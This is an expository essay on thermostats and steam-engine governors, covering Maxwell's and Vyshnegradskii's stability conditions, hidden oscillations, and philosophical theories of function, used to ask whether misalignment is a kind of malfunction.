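# Malfunction and Misalignment in Engineered Feedback Devices

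## How feedback devices work, with five problem cases

A feedback device measures a quantity and acts to reduce the difference between that quantity and a set value. Examples include the room thermostat, the float valve in a toilet cistern, the cruise control of a car and the governor that keeps an engine at a steady speed. According to *Historical Introduction*, a textbook chapter on control theory, the Greek engineer Ktesibios used feedback in the third century BC to steady a water clock, probably with a float that let in more water whenever the level fell. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* credits Cornelius Drebbel with the first independent European feedback system, an early seventeenth-century furnace regulator with screws for altering the temperature it held.

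Feedback devices break down in ordinary ways, such as when a switch sticks or a part wears. But a thermostat can also work perfectly and keep the wrong room at 20°C. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term "misalignment" for a failure that looks similar, in which a program steers effectively towards something its makers did not want. It is not obvious whether misalignment differs in kind from a breakdown or is a breakdown that looks purposeful. Thermostats and governors are useful for examining this question because anyone can follow their workings from end to end.

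### Round the loop of a thermostat

A thermostat that controls the heating of a single room is a simple feedback device. Its sensor responds to the air temperature. One early kind of sensor, which Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented in 1783 and used for central heating, was a rod of two metals that flexed as the temperature changed. A dial fixes the set point, the temperature the user has adjusted the device to hold, which here is 20°C. The thermostat compares the sensor's reading with the set point, and a switch turns the heater on if the reading is too low and off if it is too high. The heater warms the room, and the sensor responds to the new temperature, which closes the loop.

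The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a domestic furnace whose wall unit contains the sensor, the setting and the controller that compares them. The furnace and the house are also part of this loop, though they are outside the unit. A complaint about "the thermostat" may therefore concern the wall unit or the whole heating system, and the two can have different designers.

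The switch turns the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C, rather than switching at exactly 20°C. Engineers put this gap there deliberately. *Types of Feedback Control*, a teaching page from the University of Exeter's physics department, explains that without a gap, small random fluctuations in the reading would flick the heater on and off rapidly whenever the room was near the set point.

The result is a small regular cycle, whose timing is easy to work out. Suppose that it is 0°C outdoors and that the heater at full power can warm the room 30°C above the outdoors. With the heater on, the room moves towards 30°C. With the heater off, it moves towards 0°C. In both cases the rate of change is proportional to the distance still to go. Write τ for the room's time constant, the time in which an unheated room loses about 63 per cent of its excess warmth over the outdoors. Then

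time on = τ ln(10.5/9.5) ≈ 0.10τ

time off = τ ln(20.5/19.5) ≈ 0.05τ

If τ is five hours, the heater runs for half an hour, stays off for a quarter of an hour and starts again. The temperature never settles, but the device is working as intended because the designer chose the band. A technician who found the room cycling this way would leave it alone.

The temperature in a real room doesn't stay exactly within the switching band. In the University of Exeter's simulation of a small cooker, the temperature swings well outside the band because the heating element stores a good deal of heat. A good thermostat allows for such lags by turning the heater off slightly before the temperature reaches the set point (Astrom, 2006).

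The feedback loop is useful when conditions change. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5°C, the heater runs for about an hour at a time and shuts off for twelve minutes, and the room stays between 19.5 and 20.5°C. A heater on a timer that ran two-thirds of the time regardless of the weather would let the room cool to 15°C. Engineers call the cold spell a disturbance. A device's regulated variable is the quantity it actually holds steady against disturbances, whether or not anyone intended it to. Below about −10°C, this heater would run continuously and the room would still cool, which is why a furnace has to be able to supply more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year.

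### Watt's governor

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform when the driving power or the resistance varies. The version that James Watt and Matthew Boulton adapted for steam engines in the late 1780s has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which spin with the engine's shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve that admits steam, so the engine slows. If a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop, the valve opens wider, and the extra steam restores most of the lost speed. It cannot restore all of it because the valve stays wider open only while the balls hang lower, which requires the shaft to turn a little more slowly. An operator who wants exactly the old speed has to change the length of the rod between the linkage's lever and the valve,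 which serves roughly the same purpose as a thermostat's dial. The same balls measure the speed and move the valve. Engineers began to treat the sensor, controller and actuator (the part that carries out the correction) as separate parts only after about 1900, according to *Historical Introduction*.

### Three thermostats and two governors

The three thermostats below all have their dials at 20°C, with the same heater and 0°C outdoors.

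In the stuck thermostat, the switch contacts have fused, so the heater never turns off. The room passes 20.5°C, warms more and more slowly, and levels out at 30°C, where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. The sensor still responds to the air temperature but no longer affects the heater, so the loop is open. If the weather warms by 5°C, the room levels out at 35°C.

The drifted thermostat is set to 20°C, but its sensor reads 3°C low. When the room is at 20°C, the sensor registers 17°C and the heater stays on. The heater goes off at a true 23.5°C and comes on again at a true 22.5°C, so the device holds the room at 23°C and uses 15 per cent more heat than it would at 20°C. The rest of the loop still works, and it keeps the room at 23°C on both cold and mild nights. A householder who spotted the error could correct the temperature by turning the dial down to 17°C, without replacing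 anything.

The hallway thermostat works as designed, but the designer of the heating system put its sensor in the hallway, which the heater warms more than it warms the bedrooms. The hallway is at 20°C and the bedrooms are at 15°C. Turning up the dial is a poor remedy. If full power brings the hallway to 30°C, it brings the bedrooms to only 22.5°C, so heating the bedrooms to 20°C would bring the hallway to nearly 27°C.

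Engineers are familiar with cases of this kind. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat at 68°F (20°C) near a roaring fire, which leaves someone working in the study uncomfortably cold. This happened in the home of one of the textbook's authors after a renovation put new ovens against the other side of the thermostat's wall, so that baking dinner on a cold day left the study freezing. A badly placed thermostat can also make rooms too warm. In T3's *This is the worst place to put your smart thermostat*, an energy expert warns against hallways because draughts often make them colder than the rest of the house, so the boiler keeps heating living rooms that are already warm enough. A misplaced sensor is not always an oversight, because it is sometimes impossible to measure the quantity one cares about.

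Both governors hunt. Hunting is an unwanted, self-sustaining oscillation of a feedback device about the value it should hold, in which the engine runs too fast, then too slow, then too fast again. *Analysis and Correction of PG Governing Troubles*, a manual from the governor manufacturer Woodward, gives a practical test for it. The rhythmic variation stops when someone blocks the governor by hand and returns when the governor regains control. The governor therefore helps produce the oscillation, and an engine that merely ran roughly would fail this test. Hunting also differs from harmless wander, as a thermostat fault differs from the thermostat's designed cycle. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Mechanical Maintenance of Mechanical and Digital Governors for Hydroelectric Units* (2021), a manual for staff at American hydroelectric plants, sets the threshold at a peak-to-peak swing of 0.2 hertz,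 on a machine that runs at about 60 hertz while disconnected from the grid.

The worn governor once ran steadily. Its damper, a plunger moving in oil, restrains the governor's movements, but the damper has worn and oil now slips past the plunger. As a result the engine hunts, and a new damper would cure it. Maintenance staff can check for this wear directly. In the Bureau of Reclamation's dampers, a small plunger pushed off centre should take more than 50 seconds to move back an eighth of an inch when the valves are shut. A quicker return means too much oil is leaking, and the instruction is to repair or replace the damper.

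The overtuned governor hunts just as badly, yet every part matches the drawing. The fault is in the drawing, which specifies too strong a response to each change of speed. Another governor built from it, on the same engine, would hunt too. Maxwell describes something close to this in a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin built with adjustable settings. As the settings made the regulation more and more rapid, the governor eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. The parallel is not exact, because Jenkin's governor ran well at other settings and a mechanic could turn it back, whereas the overtuned governor's prescribed setting is itself the bad one.

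Someone in the engine room may find it hard to tell the two governors apart. Woodward lists a wrongly adjusted valve, worn governor parts and a linkage that needs redesign under the same symptom, an engine that hunts or surges.

### The terms and the question

The function of a device or part is what it is for, not everything it does. A thermostat clicks and takes up space on the wall, but its function is to control the heating. A particular device or part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function under the conditions its makers built it for. A thermostat that stops working underwater has not malfunctioned in this sense.

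Philosophers distinguish a token, which is a particular device, such as the thermostat on this wall, from a type, which is the model or design it is an instance of. One token can malfunction while every other token of its type works well. A design fault is a defect in the plan, so every device built correctly to that plan shares it.

Misalignment is harder to define. We can provisionally call a system misaligned when it steers towards a state other than the one its designers wanted, although AI researchers do not all agree on whose wishes should count.

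Three of the cases look easy to sort with these terms. The stuck thermostat and the worn governor seem to be malfunctions, and the overtuned governor seems to have a design fault. The hallway thermostat fits the working definition of misalignment, because it steers the hallway to 20°C when the designer presumably wanted comfortable bedrooms. But the plan of the heating system is also defective, and it is not clear that the word "misalignment" tells us anything more. The drifted thermostat is harder to classify, because one of its parts has failed but it still steers reliably, in any weather, to a temperature that nobody chose.

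It is unclear whether steering to the wrong state requires something that plain failure does not, such as a purpose or a represented goal inside the device. Engineers can usually work without knowing the answer. *Historical Introduction* states what is probably their common view, that science has stopped attributing purpose to objects in themselves and that engineers design machines for tasks they have defined beforehand. On this view, the purpose belongs to the engineer. That may be enough to explain why 15°C in the bedrooms is a failure, but it leaves open whether the thermostat itself is aiming at anything.

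There are four main answers. The first treats misalignment as a kind of malfunction and relies on philosophers' theories of what gives a thing its function. The second, from the philosophy of engineering, locates the fault in the design, so the device itself need not have failed. The third goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. It allows a feedback device a purpose of its own, which can differ from its designer's. The fourth draws on theories of representation. On this view, only a system that represents a goal can be misaligned, which raises the question of whether a dial or the length of a rod could represent one. Few of the writers behind these positions discuss misalignment by name, so applying their views to a hallway sensor goes a step beyond what they wrote.

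## Why governors hunt

The worn governor and the overtuned governor both hunt, but for different reasons, and Maxwell's 1868 paper explains both with a single inequality. Bissell traces the work to an electrical experiment in which a coil had to turn at a constant speed. The astronomer George Airy had already shown in 1840, while studying the drive that keeps a telescope pointed at a star, that feedback can make a machine unsteady, and Maxwell worked out the conditions under which this happens.

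### Moderators and steady offset

Maxwell first distinguishes moderators from governors proper. In a moderator, the correcting force depends directly on the error in speed. One example is a clockwork in which a pendulum ball circles inside a case. If the clockwork speeds up, the ball presses harder on the case, and the added friction slows the clockwork.

Write v for the speed of the machine's main shaft and V for its normal speed, at which the correction is zero. P is the driving power and R the resistance of the load, both expressed as turning forces on the shaft. M is the machine's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change its speed, and F is the correcting force for each unit of excess speed. Then

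M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

The speed stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

v = V + (P − R)/F

Suppose that V = 100 and F = 1, in any consistent units. If the drive exceeds the load by 5, the machine settles at 105, because the moderator adds resistance only when the shaft turns faster than V. A moderator ten times as strong would settle at 100.5. Engineers call this remaining error the offset, and no finite strength removes it. Nothing in the machine is broken, but a buyer who wanted exactly 100 at every load has bought the wrong kind of regulator. This simple moderator also cannot hunt, because any departure from the final speed dies away smoothly.

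Watt's governor leaves an offset of this kind, so in Maxwell's terms it is a moderator. According to Bissell, engineers of the period said that it could moderate but not regulate. It can still hunt, because its balls have inertia, which the equation above leaves out.

In a governor proper, the error in speed drives a separate moving piece, which keeps adding resistance while the shaft runs fast and keeps removing it while the shaft runs slow. The correction therefore stops changing only at the normal speed, whatever the load. Engineers now call this integral action because the correction accumulates over time.

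### Jenkin's governor

The Clerk Maxwell Foundation notes that Maxwell analyses most fully the governor built by Fleeming Jenkin, his colleague on the electrical standards committee. A centrifugal piece turns with the main shaft and rubs against the edge of a loose wheel on the same axis. When the shaft runs fast, the friction turns the wheel, which tightens a brake on the shaft. A hanging weight pulls the wheel the other way, loosening the brake when the shaft runs slow. The weight hangs in a viscous liquid that resists quick movements.

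M, P, R and v keep their meanings, and the analysis needs these further symbols:

- y is the angle through which the loose wheel has turned.
- B is the moment of inertia of the wheel and the parts that move with it.
- V₁ is the lowest speed at which the governor acts.
- F is the force of friction between the centrifugal piece and the wheel for each unit of speed above V₁.
- W is the pull of the weight.
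- Y is the damping, the resistance to the wheel's movement for each unit of the wheel's own speed.
- G is the braking force on the shaft for each unit of y.

The friction actually rises with the square of the speed. Maxwell replaces the curve with a straight line, which is reasonable because the speed varies only within narrow limits. The wheel and the shaft then obey

B d²y/dt² = F(v − V₁) − Y dy/dt − W

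M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V₁) − Gy

If the wheel has come to rest, the first equation leaves F(v − V₁) = W, so the shaft must be turning at

V = V₁ + W/F

The load does not appear in this formula. With V₁ = 95, W = 5 and F = 1, the normal speed is 100. Suppose G = 1 and the drive exceeds the load by 10. The second equation then gives a wheel position of y = 5. If the excess rises to 15, the wheel moves to y = 10 and the shaft can return to 100, whereas a moderator of the same strength would keep running 5 units too fast.

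All this describes the machine once it has settled, and it may never settle. To find out, suppose that something has slightly displaced the speed and the wheel, and look for departures that change with time as e^(nt). The first equation makes (Bn² + Yn) times the wheel's departure equal to F times the departure in speed. The second makes (Mn + F) times the departure in speed equal to −G times the wheel's departure. Both can hold only if (Mn + F)(Bn² + Yn) + FG = 0, which multiplies out to Maxwell's cubic:

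MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0

A cubic has three roots, and each contributes a component to the motion. One root is always real and negative, and its component dies away smoothly. The other two may form a complex pair, a ± b√−1, which gives an oscillation whose size is proportional to e^(at). The oscillation shrinks if a is negative, stays the same size if a is zero, and grows if a is positive.

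Maxwell states the condition for stability without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Divide the cubic by MB and write it as n³ + c₁n² + c₂n + c₃ = 0, where all the coefficients are positive if there is any damping. Now factor the left side into (n + r)(n² + sn + u), where −r is the negative real root. Comparing coefficients gives c₁ = r + s, c₂ = rs + u and c₃ = ru, and therefore

c₁c₂ − c₃ = s(r² + c₂)

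The bracket is positive, so s is positive exactly when c₁c₂ exceeds c₃. The real part of the complex pair is −s/2, so this is also exactly when the oscillation dies away. In the original symbols, the governor is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B

The physical cause of hunting is delay. The wheel keeps tightening the brake as long as the shaft runs fast, so the brake is at or near its tightest just as the speed returns to normal. The shaft therefore slows too far, and the wheel then loosens the brake too late. Damping limits how far the wheel overruns, and G determines how strongly each overrun affects the shaft.

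If Y is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero and the governor is unstable however weak its brake. The settled state in Maxwell's equations for a governor without friction is therefore misleading, because the governor never reaches it. In that state, the shaft would have regained its normal speed and even the position it would have reached with no disturbance.

Maxwell's remedy is to make Y large enough compared with G, by hanging the weight in a viscous liquid if the axle lubricant is not viscous enough. In some governors, then, the grease may be all that prevents hunting, whether or not anyone applied it for that purpose.

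He also explains how to measure the two strengths, F and G. With the wheel fixed and the brake out of gear, the machine behaves as a moderator, and dividing a change in driving power by the resulting change in speed gives F. With the governor working again, dividing a change in driving power by the resulting change in the brake's position gives G.

### The worn governor and the overtuned governor

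When M, B, F and G all equal 1, the condition becomes Y(1 + Y) > 1, so the damping Y must exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A governor with Y = 1 satisfies it. Solving the cubic shows how quickly a disturbance shrinks or grows in this governor and in three variants. All four have M = B = 1, V₁ = 95 and W = 5.

| Governor | F | Y | G | (F + Y)Y | Size of a swing after one full cycle | V₁ + W/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
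| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 36% of the previous swing | 100 |
| Worn damper | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 139% | 100 |
| Overtuned design | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 160% | 100 |
| Worn rubbing surface | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 43% | 101.25 |

A governor is stable when the value in the fifth column exceeds G. Wear that halves the damping makes the sound governor hunt. A governor built to a drawing that specifies the original damping but a brake three times as strong also hunts, because with Y = 1 the limit on G is 2. In the equations the swings grow forever, but in a real machine, as Maxwell observes, they grow until the governor reaches the limits of its travel.

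The intended speed, V₁ + W/F, contains neither Y nor G. The two hunting governors therefore have the same target as the sound one, and by the working definition of misalignment neither is misaligned. Each swings about the speed its designer wanted and fails to settle there. (The average speed may shift somewhat once the mechanism is hitting its stops, because the equations no longer hold.)

The last governor in the table is the reverse case. The normal speed in Jenkin's design depends partly on the friction between two surfaces whose condition nobody can keep constant, which Maxwell counts as a disadvantage. If the surfaces become smoother and F falls to 0.8, the governor still settles, but at 101.25. Like the drifted thermostat, it holds a steady value that nobody chose.

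The inequality does not show which of its quantities is at fault. Weakening the brake to below 0.75 would steady the worn governor, and raising the damping above about 1.30 would steady the overtuned one. An engineer can identify the worn damper as the part that has changed only by comparing the governor with its drawing. Theories of function disagree about whether a governor that matches its drawing but still hunts has malfunctioned.

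Maxwell thought inventors design a governor that hunts because they "naturally confine their attention to the way in which it is designed to act". The intended action usually corresponds to the real root of the equation, and they overlook the motions that belong to the complex pair of roots.

The example supports his claim. When G rises from 1 to 3, the real root moves from about −1.75 to −2.17, so the smooth part of the governor's return becomes faster. But the real part of the complex pair rises from −0.12 to +0.09, so the governor hunts. A designer who considered only the smooth part would see an improvement.

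Maxwell also considered a compound governor that combined Jenkin's arrangement with one by William Thomson, and its equation was of the fifth degree. He found two conditions necessary for stability but could not show that they were sufficient, although the machine had already been built and used. Edward Routh supplied a general criterion in the essay that won the 1877 Adams Prize, a Cambridge mathematics award. According to Bissell, Maxwell was one of the examiners.

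### Vyshnegradskii's condition

Jenkin's governor was a laboratory instrument. Most working governors were Watt's type, and England alone had about 75,000 steam engines fitted with them in 1868, according to *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021). The paper adds that the engines often ran unsteadily and accidents were common.

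Ivan Vyshnegradskii, who directed the St Petersburg Technological Institute and later became Russia's finance minister, published an analysis of the engine and Watt's governor together in 1876. His model includes the inertia of the balls. The control theorist Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives a condition for stability equivalent to

bJ/m > 2L/ω₀

Here b is the friction in the governor, J the moment of inertia of the flywheel, m the mass of a ball, L the load and ω₀ the steady speed. In this model the steady speed falls by ω₀/2L for each extra unit of load. This drop is the offset, also called the nonuniformity, and the condition requires bJ/m times the nonuniformity to exceed 1. The offset therefore helps keep a Watt governor stable, and a designer who reduces it must increase bJ/m to compensate.

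Åström lists four design rules that follow. Heavier balls, less friction in the governor, a flywheel with less inertia and a smaller nonuniformity all make hunting more likely. A nineteenth-century engine builder could easily have taken any of these changes for an improvement, since heavier balls can move a stiffer valve and a smaller nonuniformity means closer regulation. This fits the history that Sotomayor, Mello and Braga relay in *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, in which design improvements towards the middle of the century made governors less reliable.

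Jenkin's governor is an exception to the rule about flywheels. A larger M reduces the left side of Maxwell's inequality, so a heavier flywheel makes the governor more likely to hunt. With B = F = G = 1 and Y = 0.8, it is stable when M = 1 and hunts when M = 10. This happens because the governor's rubbing piece slows the shaft directly, which has less effect on a heavier shaft. A governor of this kind could start to hunt because someone changed the flywheel, even if all its own parts were in good order.

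Vyshnegradskii also reduced his equation to a standard form, which Bissell reproduces. With p and q for its two parameters, it is

φ³ + pφ² + qφ + 1 = 0

The governor is stable when pq > 1, by the same rule as before. On a chart of p against q, the worn governor lies at (1.5, 0.5). Changing the unit of time puts the overtuned governor in the same form, at about (1.39, 0.48), very close to the worn one. It swings about 50% faster, but the two motions are otherwise much alike, which helps explain why someone in the engine room has trouble telling them apart.

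Few designers could have used the stability conditions at first. Åström quotes a historian who judged that knowledge of them hardly spread beyond Maxwell's scientific circle for many years.

### Dry friction and hidden oscillations

Maxwell's Y and Vyshnegradskii's b both stand for a resistance proportional to speed, like that of oil. Dry friction, by contrast, exerts nearly the same force whether a part moves slowly or quickly, and it can hold a part still against a small push.

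Vyshnegradskii left dry friction out of his calculation but, as Kuznetsov and colleagues recount, conjectured on engineering grounds that meeting his condition would still prevent unwanted oscillation from any starting state. In 1885 H. Léauté showed that governors with dry friction can keep oscillating, and Nikolai Zhukovsky used this result to criticise Vyshnegradskii's approach. In the 1940s A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier proved the conjecture for the model with dry friction included.

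A governor that fails the condition may still appear sound. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, studied a Watt governor with dry friction. Without that friction, their equations reduce to Vyshnegradskii's standard form, in which p is the oil-like damping and q is the stiffness that returns the balls to position. They confirmed that pq = 1 is the exact boundary of global stability, meaning stability after a disturbance of any size.

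They then simulated particular governors with p = 1. At q = 1.4 the governor is globally stable. At q = 0.75 it is only locally stable, so it settles after a small disturbance but not after every large one. At q = 0.5 they class it as unstable.

The middle case has pq = 0.75, and without dry friction it would hunt after the slightest disturbance. Dry friction stays about the same as the swing grows, while the other forces become much greater, so it can stop a small swing but has little effect on a big one. The equations also imply that the largest disturbance the governor can absorb is proportional to the dry friction, so a fitter who halved the friction by cleaning and polishing the joints would also halve that limit.

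Kuznetsov and colleagues call an oscillation self-excited if it grows out of an unstable steady state, and hidden if no starting point close to a steady state leads to it. The worn and overtuned governors, as Maxwell's equations describe them, have self-excited oscillations, which anyone who starts the engine will soon see. A hidden oscillation appears only after a large enough disturbance.

Suppose a maker tests the governor with q = 0.75 by adding or removing a tenth of the engine's load. The governor settles every time, and the maker puts the design into production. Some years later a drive belt snaps, one of the engines loses its whole load at once, and its governor begins to hunt. The governor need not have a worn part, though the owner will probably look for one. It could have hunted on the day of the trials, and so could every other governor of that design. The trials established only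 that the design was stable for disturbances of the size the maker tried, with the joints in their condition at the time.

Whether a governor hunts also depends on the engine. Some engines partly correct their own departures from the steady state, which engineers call self-regulation. When Furtat and Kuznetsov added a little self-regulation, the governor with q = 0.75 became globally stable and the one with q = 0.5 became locally stable. A design that passed its trials on such an engine could therefore hunt on one with less self-regulation.

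Meeting Vyshnegradskii's condition is a better safeguard than passing a few trials, but the proof applies to a simplified model in which the governor moves only slightly. Sotomayor and colleagues kept the full geometry of the swinging arms and left out dry friction. They found a range of designs that satisfy the condition for small disturbances but can still run stably in two ways, at a steady speed or with a small permanent oscillation, depending on how the machine reached its present settings. They suggest this may explain the hunting in early governors, but they did not test their mathematical result on an actual engine. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that hidden oscillations also occur in models of a Watt governor with a servo motor, even when the usual checks on simplified, linear versions of the system reveal no problem.

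Computer simulation can miss these oscillations for the same reason a cautious trial does. *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (Kuznetsov, 2015) describes the standard procedure, which is to start the simulated system near a steady state and see where it goes. This finds self-excited oscillations but can miss hidden ones.

Even a simulation with a suitable starting point can give the wrong result. Kuznetsov gives the example of a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps one oscillator in step with another. The simulated circuit synchronized under a widely used program's default settings, but never did with a finer numerical tolerance. The coarser calculation had skipped past a hidden oscillation.

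Similar problems arise in aircraft, whose control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, a 2017 paper, calls simple computer modelling unreliable for studying these problems. Kuznetsov cites the April 1992 crash of a YF-22 fighter, which other researchers had used to illustrate that stability in simulation does not guarantee stability in the physical system.

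## The view that misalignment is a kind of malfunction

The simplest view of misalignment is that a thermostat that holds the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, because it does not do what its maker built it to do. On this view, how steadily it holds that temperature is a detail of how it fails. Similarly, a clock whose pendulum is slightly too short consistently gains several minutes a day, but people consider it a bad clock, and nobody concludes that it is aiming at a time of its own.

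The argument's premises are that a device is for whatever its makers built it to do, and that a device that does not do what it is for has malfunctioned. It follows that a device steering towards a state its designers did not want is malfunctioning. This conclusion does not depend on there being a purpose or goal inside the device.

Jenkin's governor gives this view some support. With a smooth rubbing surface it settles at the wrong speed, and with a worn damper its speed oscillates. Only the first fault fits the working definition of misalignment, but a mechanic would put both down to wear and replace the worn part. The error in speed also grows continuously from zero as the surface wears. It is hard to believe that at some point the governor stops being slightly inaccurate and acquires a target of its own.

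Whether misalignment is a kind of malfunction depends largely on what determines a device's function. If a device's function were whatever it does, the drifted thermostat's function would be to hold the room at 23°C, and it could never fail. A defender of the view therefore needs a theory on which a device can have a function it does not perform.

### Functions that come from history

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A governor's damper is there because it slows the governor's movements. It may also drip oil, but that is not its function because nobody fitted it to drip oil. The etiological theory, which starts from Wright's formula, holds that an item's function is the effect that explains, through the item's history, why it exists.

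Read literally, the formula requires X to do Z, so a broken part that doesn't do Z would not have Z as its function. The formula also counts some effects as functions when they are not, as Christopher Boorse pointed out with the example of a hose that leaks gas. The gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have mended the leak. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

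Ruth Millikan's theory avoids both problems by defining an item's function by what its ancestors did. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defends a definition that first appeared in a 1984 book. Roughly, an item's proper function is something that earlier items of its kind did and that helps explain why more of them came to exist. Factories make thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms at a steady temperature, not because they clicked. The leak in the hose is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no proper function.

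A historical standard of this kind still applies to a device after it breaks. The stuck thermostat's contacts have fused, but it is still a copy of thermostats that switched heaters on and off, and it is still on the wall because they succeeded. A major theme of Millikan's paper is that theories without this historical element give poor accounts of items that cannot perform their functions.

Karen Neander gave the biological version its best-known form, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Both philosophers used such functions partly to explain how a mental state can represent something wrongly.

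Buller (1998) argues in *Etiological Theories of Function* that the various formulations of the etiological theory express two different theories. The strong theory requires that selection favoured the trait over some alternative. The weak theory requires only that the trait contributed to its bearers' fitness and was reproduced as a result, whether or not an alternative ever existed.

The weak theory fits manufactured goods better. Artiga observes in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that an umbrella would have the same function even if no other type of umbrella had ever existed. Likewise, if only one model of thermostat had ever existed, and people kept making it because it worked, it would still be for controlling the heating.

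Both theories need a restriction, which Buller illustrates with a fruit fly gene called the segregation distorter. The gene spreads by disabling sperm that carry the rival version, but biologists do not regard disabling sperm as its function. A thermostat that burns out after two winters could spread in a similar way if its owners always replaced it with the same model. Its early failure would help explain why the factory made so many. For the biological case, Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested counting an effect as a function only if it also benefits a larger system, and a householder would probably accept the same rule for thermostats.

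With this restriction, the historical theory clearly counts the stuck thermostat, the drifted thermostat and the worn governor as malfunctioning, because each is a copy of devices that did something useful and each fails to do it. The theory does not distinguish a thermostat that has stopped regulating from one that regulates to the wrong temperature.

### What a part contributes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that a function explains why an item is there. In one of his examples, a large stone in a ruin fell onto a mosaic and stuck there. Local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries, so telling the time is its function, but nobody put it there for that reason. Cummins argues that in science, functions explain how a larger system does what it does.

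His definition starts from some capacity of a system, such as a thermostat's capacity to keep a room at a steady temperature. An analysis explains this capacity by the simpler capacities of the parts and the way they are organised. Relative to that analysis, a part's function is to φ if it can φ in the system and the analysis appropriately and adequately accounts for the system's capacity partly by appealing to the part's capacity to φ. The sensor's function is to respond to the air temperature, and the switch's function is to turn the heater on and off.

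The usual objection is that this definition leaves no room for malfunction. A fused switch cannot turn the heater off, so by this standard turning it off is not the switch's function, and the switch has not failed. The definition also applies to any capacity that someone wants to explain. The drifted thermostat has a capacity to hold the room at 23°C with its dial at 20°C, and its low-reading sensor counts as functioning properly because it contributes to that capacity. A leaky damper likewise contributes to a hunting governor's capacity to swing.

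Cummins holds that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type, and that the organisation of the parts helps explain what the system does. This allows him to dismiss an analysis of the heart as a contributor to the body's noises. But Maxwell's account of hunting easily meets the condition, because none of the governor's parts hunts by itself and the oscillation comes from the way they interact. On a theory that considers only contributions, hunting and steady running seem to be equally good subjects for analysis.

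A follower of Cummins can reply that whether a part is "capable" of something depends on the conditions. The fused switch can turn the heater off once a technician has separated its contacts, and the drifted thermostat can hold the room at 20°C if the dial is set to 17°C. A defective part would then be one that makes its contribution only under special conditions. This is a reasonable account of what a repairer needs to know, but it does not explain why setting the dial to 17°C is a special condition and setting it to 20°C is an ordinary one. The obvious explanation is that the maker intended the thermostat to hold the room at the temperature shown on its dial.

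Cummins would probably not object to this answer for engineered devices such as thermostats, which have designers. He concedes in a footnote that, with the designer's intentions in mind, one can properly say that something's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot prevent them. He sets such cases aside because the systems that interest him, brains and societies, have no designers.

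The two approaches are also partly compatible. Buller argues that even the strong etiological theory needs an analysis like Cummins's to identify which of a trait's effects contributed to fitness. Millikan, in a later paper, treats proper functions and "Cummins functions" as separate notions that both appear useful in biology. But a list of contributions is not enough to decide whether a device has failed.

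### Baker's definition

For a manufactured device there is a more direct source of a standard, which is what somebody meant the device to do. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, uses it to define a malfunction of an artifact. The event must meet two conditions:

- (a) It is a failure to perform the artifact's intended function, and it is physically possible to perform that function.
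- (b) It occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under conditions for which it was designed.

Clause (a) requires physical possibility, which excludes perpetual-motion machines and amulets. Baker allows that an amulet's function is to protect its wearer, but denies that it malfunctions when it fails to.

Clause (a) should be read as excluding only functions that nothing could perform. A Jenkin governor with no damping cannot run steadily, though other governors can. If the clause also excluded whatever was impossible for the particular machine, many design faults would not count as malfunctions, and neither would the fused switch. That would conflict with Baker's view that defective designs are among the sources of malfunction.

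Clause (b) excludes failures that are not due to a fault in the artifact. A car without fuel and a computer operated by a two-year-old have not malfunctioned, because nobody designed them to work in those conditions. For the same reason, a thermostat does not malfunction during a power cut or on a night colder than its designer allowed for.

The stuck thermostat meets both conditions. Its intended function is to keep the room at the temperature on the dial, many thermostats do this, and the householder has set the dial correctly on an ordinarily cold day. The worn governor also meets them, because its maker built it to keep the engine's speed steady and it no longer does.

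The drifted thermostat malfunctions because it holds the room 3°C above the setting on the dial. Suppose the householder gets the 20°C they want by turning the dial down to 17°C. The thermostat is still malfunctioning if its function is to match the dial, but not if its function is to give the householder the chosen temperature. Baker's definition does not specify which function the thermostat has.

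The definition does not require a damaged part, so the overtuned governor malfunctions when it hunts, even though every part matches the drawing. Baker's examples include a key made of soft metal, mortar with too much sand, the punctured space shuttle *Columbia* and the petrol tank of the Ford Pinto, which exploded on impact because of its design. Some philosophers of engineering, however, would blame the governor's plan and not the device.

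Whether a governor has malfunctioned can depend on how its operator set it. If a careless mechanic turned up the settings of Jenkin's adjustable governor until it hunted, its motion might look just like the overtuned governor's, but it would not have malfunctioned, because a competent operator would have chosen other settings. The overtuned governor's hunting can't be explained by an operator's poor choice of settings.

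A governor that passes its trials and hunts only when a drive belt snaps is a less clear case. It malfunctions if its maker designed it to cope with losing the whole load at once. If the maker never considered snapped belts, the answer depends on whether "conditions for which it was designed" means the conditions the maker had in mind or those in which people ordinarily expect a governor to work.

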